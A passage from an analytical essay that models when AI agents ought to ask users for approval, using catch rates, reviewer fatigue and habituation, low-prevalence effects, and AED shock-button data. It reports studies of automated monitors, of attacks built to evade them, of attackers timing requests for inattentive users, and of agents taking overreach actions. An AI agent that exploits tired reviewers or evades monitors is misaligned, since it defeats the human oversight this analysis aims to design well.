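| The details, instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 0.18% to 2.6% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence (the best prompt) | 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.19% to 3.4% |

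The lower limit hardly moves because it depends on the ratio of f to d, and both rose as the prompts improved. The upper limit depends mainly on how much harm users miss, which fell by more than half. Better prompts therefore mainly raise the point at which the system should refuse. They don't reduce the number of questions and may increase it, because the system should now ask about some actions it would otherwise have refused.

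These limits look more exact than they are. Only 20 people used each prompt, and a company can rarely estimate the chance of harm to a tenth of a percentage point. The size of the loss matters more than either of these uncertainties. If an undo function cuts the loss from 100 times the benefit to ten times, the range for the conventional prompt becomes 1.8% to 14%, and the agent no longer needs to ask about an action with a 1% chance of harm. For actions it should still ask about, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the prompt show whether the user could recover from them.

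The same formulas work for software that reviews actions in the user's place. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, a monitor flagged or could not assess 113 of 120 violations and seven of 120 legitimate actions. If the system blocked every action in both groups, automatic review would be the best of the three choices from 0.06% to 14%. That range is much wider than for any of the prompts, although the test used scripted cases rather than real work.

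### How stress, fatigue and delay narrow the range

A frightened user may not answer at all. Suppose that 30% of users freeze when they see the conventional prompt. If the system then does nothing, silence counts as rejection, and asking is best only from 0.58% to 1.6%. If the system goes ahead, silence counts as approval, and the range is 0.18% to 1.4%. The system's default therefore determines which end of the range is cut. Stress could also make users who answer less accurate, but none of the approval experiments measured how much.

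Fatigue has a larger effect. The calculation can use the catch rates from Anthropic's tester study, about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts, which can stand in for the rate at which they reject legitimate actions. Asking is then best when the probability that the action is harmful is between 0.18% and 1.2% early in the session, and between 0.60% and 1.0% later. The largest burden asking can impose and still be worthwhile falls from 14% of the action's benefit to 2%. Tired users may also reject fewer legitimate actions, which would reduce the 0.60% limit.

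Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the study did not measure code quality directly.

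Harmful requests are also easier to miss when they are rare. Half of the requests in the four-prompt experiment were harmful, but by the calculation, asking is worth it when only about one in 100 is. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

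False alarms also fall when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. If the same holds for approvals, a user might catch 20% of harmful actions and wrongly reject 2% of legitimate ones. Asking would then be the best choice when the chance of harm is between 0.10% and 1.2%, if asking didn't reduce the action's benefit. If it reduced the benefit by a tenth, the range would narrow to between 0.60% and 1.1%. With the same reduction, the range for the conventional prompt, using its measured error rates, is 0.41% to 1.5%.

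The best prompt took users about twice as long as the conventional one, so if time is the only drawback, asking with it uses up about a fifth of the benefit. It is then worth using when the chance of harm is between 0.45% and 2.6%, but it beats the conventional prompt only above 0.52%.

Waiting for the user can take much longer than reading. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for an answer before asking a busy person. In one example, the agent asks at once if a question would burden the person little, but only after six failed searches if the burden would be very large. Before requesting approval, an agent could likewise look for information that settles whether the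 action is harmful.

An extra question partway through a task can save time overall, because the user can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) used a model of users' time to decide where to place these confirmations. Among 48 participants, this cut completion time by 13.54% compared with one confirmation at the end, and 81% preferred it.

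But each question also uses attention that the user needs for other questions. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* compares this to pollution because an unnecessary prompt harms everyone else who needs the user's attention. A company that counts only the seconds spent on its own prompt will set *a* too low and ask too often.

### The shock button on an AED

For an AED, a harmful action is an unneeded shock, and a wrong rejection is an operator's failure to give a needed one. In the recordings that Zijlstra and colleagues analysed, a perfect veto could have mattered in the two cases where a wrong shock changed the patient's rhythm, but operators failed to deliver 33 recommended shocks.

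The harm from those 33 failures depends on how long the patients then waited for a shock. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 witnessed cardiac arrests. About half of the patients survived, and each minute of delay was associated with a 6% lower probability of survival. If each of the 33 shocks came two minutes late, about two more patients would die, and if each came five minutes late, about four more would. These estimates are rough because the 6% applies to a patient's first shock, and some of the 33 may have been later ones.

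Even a perfect veto that saved a life both times would save only as many lives as the two-minute delays lose. A bystander who can't read a heart rhythm would catch few of the machine's mistakes, so hesitation almost certainly loses more lives than the veto saves. That doesn't settle whether to remove the button, because Beckers and colleagues recorded slower shocks with the automatic model.

The button also lets the operator protect other people from the shock, although the trial by Hosmans and colleagues found no such advantage. The second bystander, who had been touching the manikin's upper arm, was clear when the shock came in 23% of cases with the button and 37% with the automatic model, a difference that could be due to chance.

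The harm to a bystander is usually small. *Is external defibrillation an electric threat for bystanders?* reviewed cases in which people often reported tingling and minor burns, but it found no account of a life-threatening condition or lasting disability from a shock meant for a patient. The button does protect bystanders, but that benefit can justify very few missed shocks.

### Shared mistakes, attackers and preferences

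The formulas assume that the user is equally likely to catch every harmful action. In practice, the user is more likely to miss an action that the software also missed. Anthropic's testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that its automatic check caught, but only 5% of those it missed (six of 116). If users see only the actions that have passed such a check, a catch rate measured on people reviewing every action will overstate how many harmful ones they catch.

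An attacker can make this worse by sending a harmful request when the user is least likely to catch it, such as after 50 harmless requests or while the user is rushing to catch a train. The relevant catch rate is then the user's lowest, not their average. Attackers can also adapt to software monitors. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor against attacks designed to evade it, the share of multi-step violations it detected fell from 86% to 75%.

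The calculation also assumes that someone has correctly labelled each action as harmful or legitimate. For example, booking the airport ride was part of the task in Yan's experiment, but a user might still want the agent to ask before spending money. The formulas give no value to being asked or to the user's right to decide about their own money and messages.

That omission can change the recommendation. When a model checked actions first in Yan's experiment, it referred ten to each user, who approved an average of 3.2 overreach actions and about 2.7 legitimate ones. If one overreach action does as much harm as one legitimate action does good, refusing all ten would have been better than asking, unless users wanted some of the overreach, such as the call to the airport.

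In an emergency, refusing can cause harm, so its value isn't really zero. The formulas still work if C includes the harm that a needed action would prevent, which can make C as large as L or larger. If C equals L, then with the conventional prompt's error rates, acting without asking is the best choice until the chance of a mistake reaches 16%. If a needed call for help does 100 times as much good as a false one does harm, that limit rises to about 95%.
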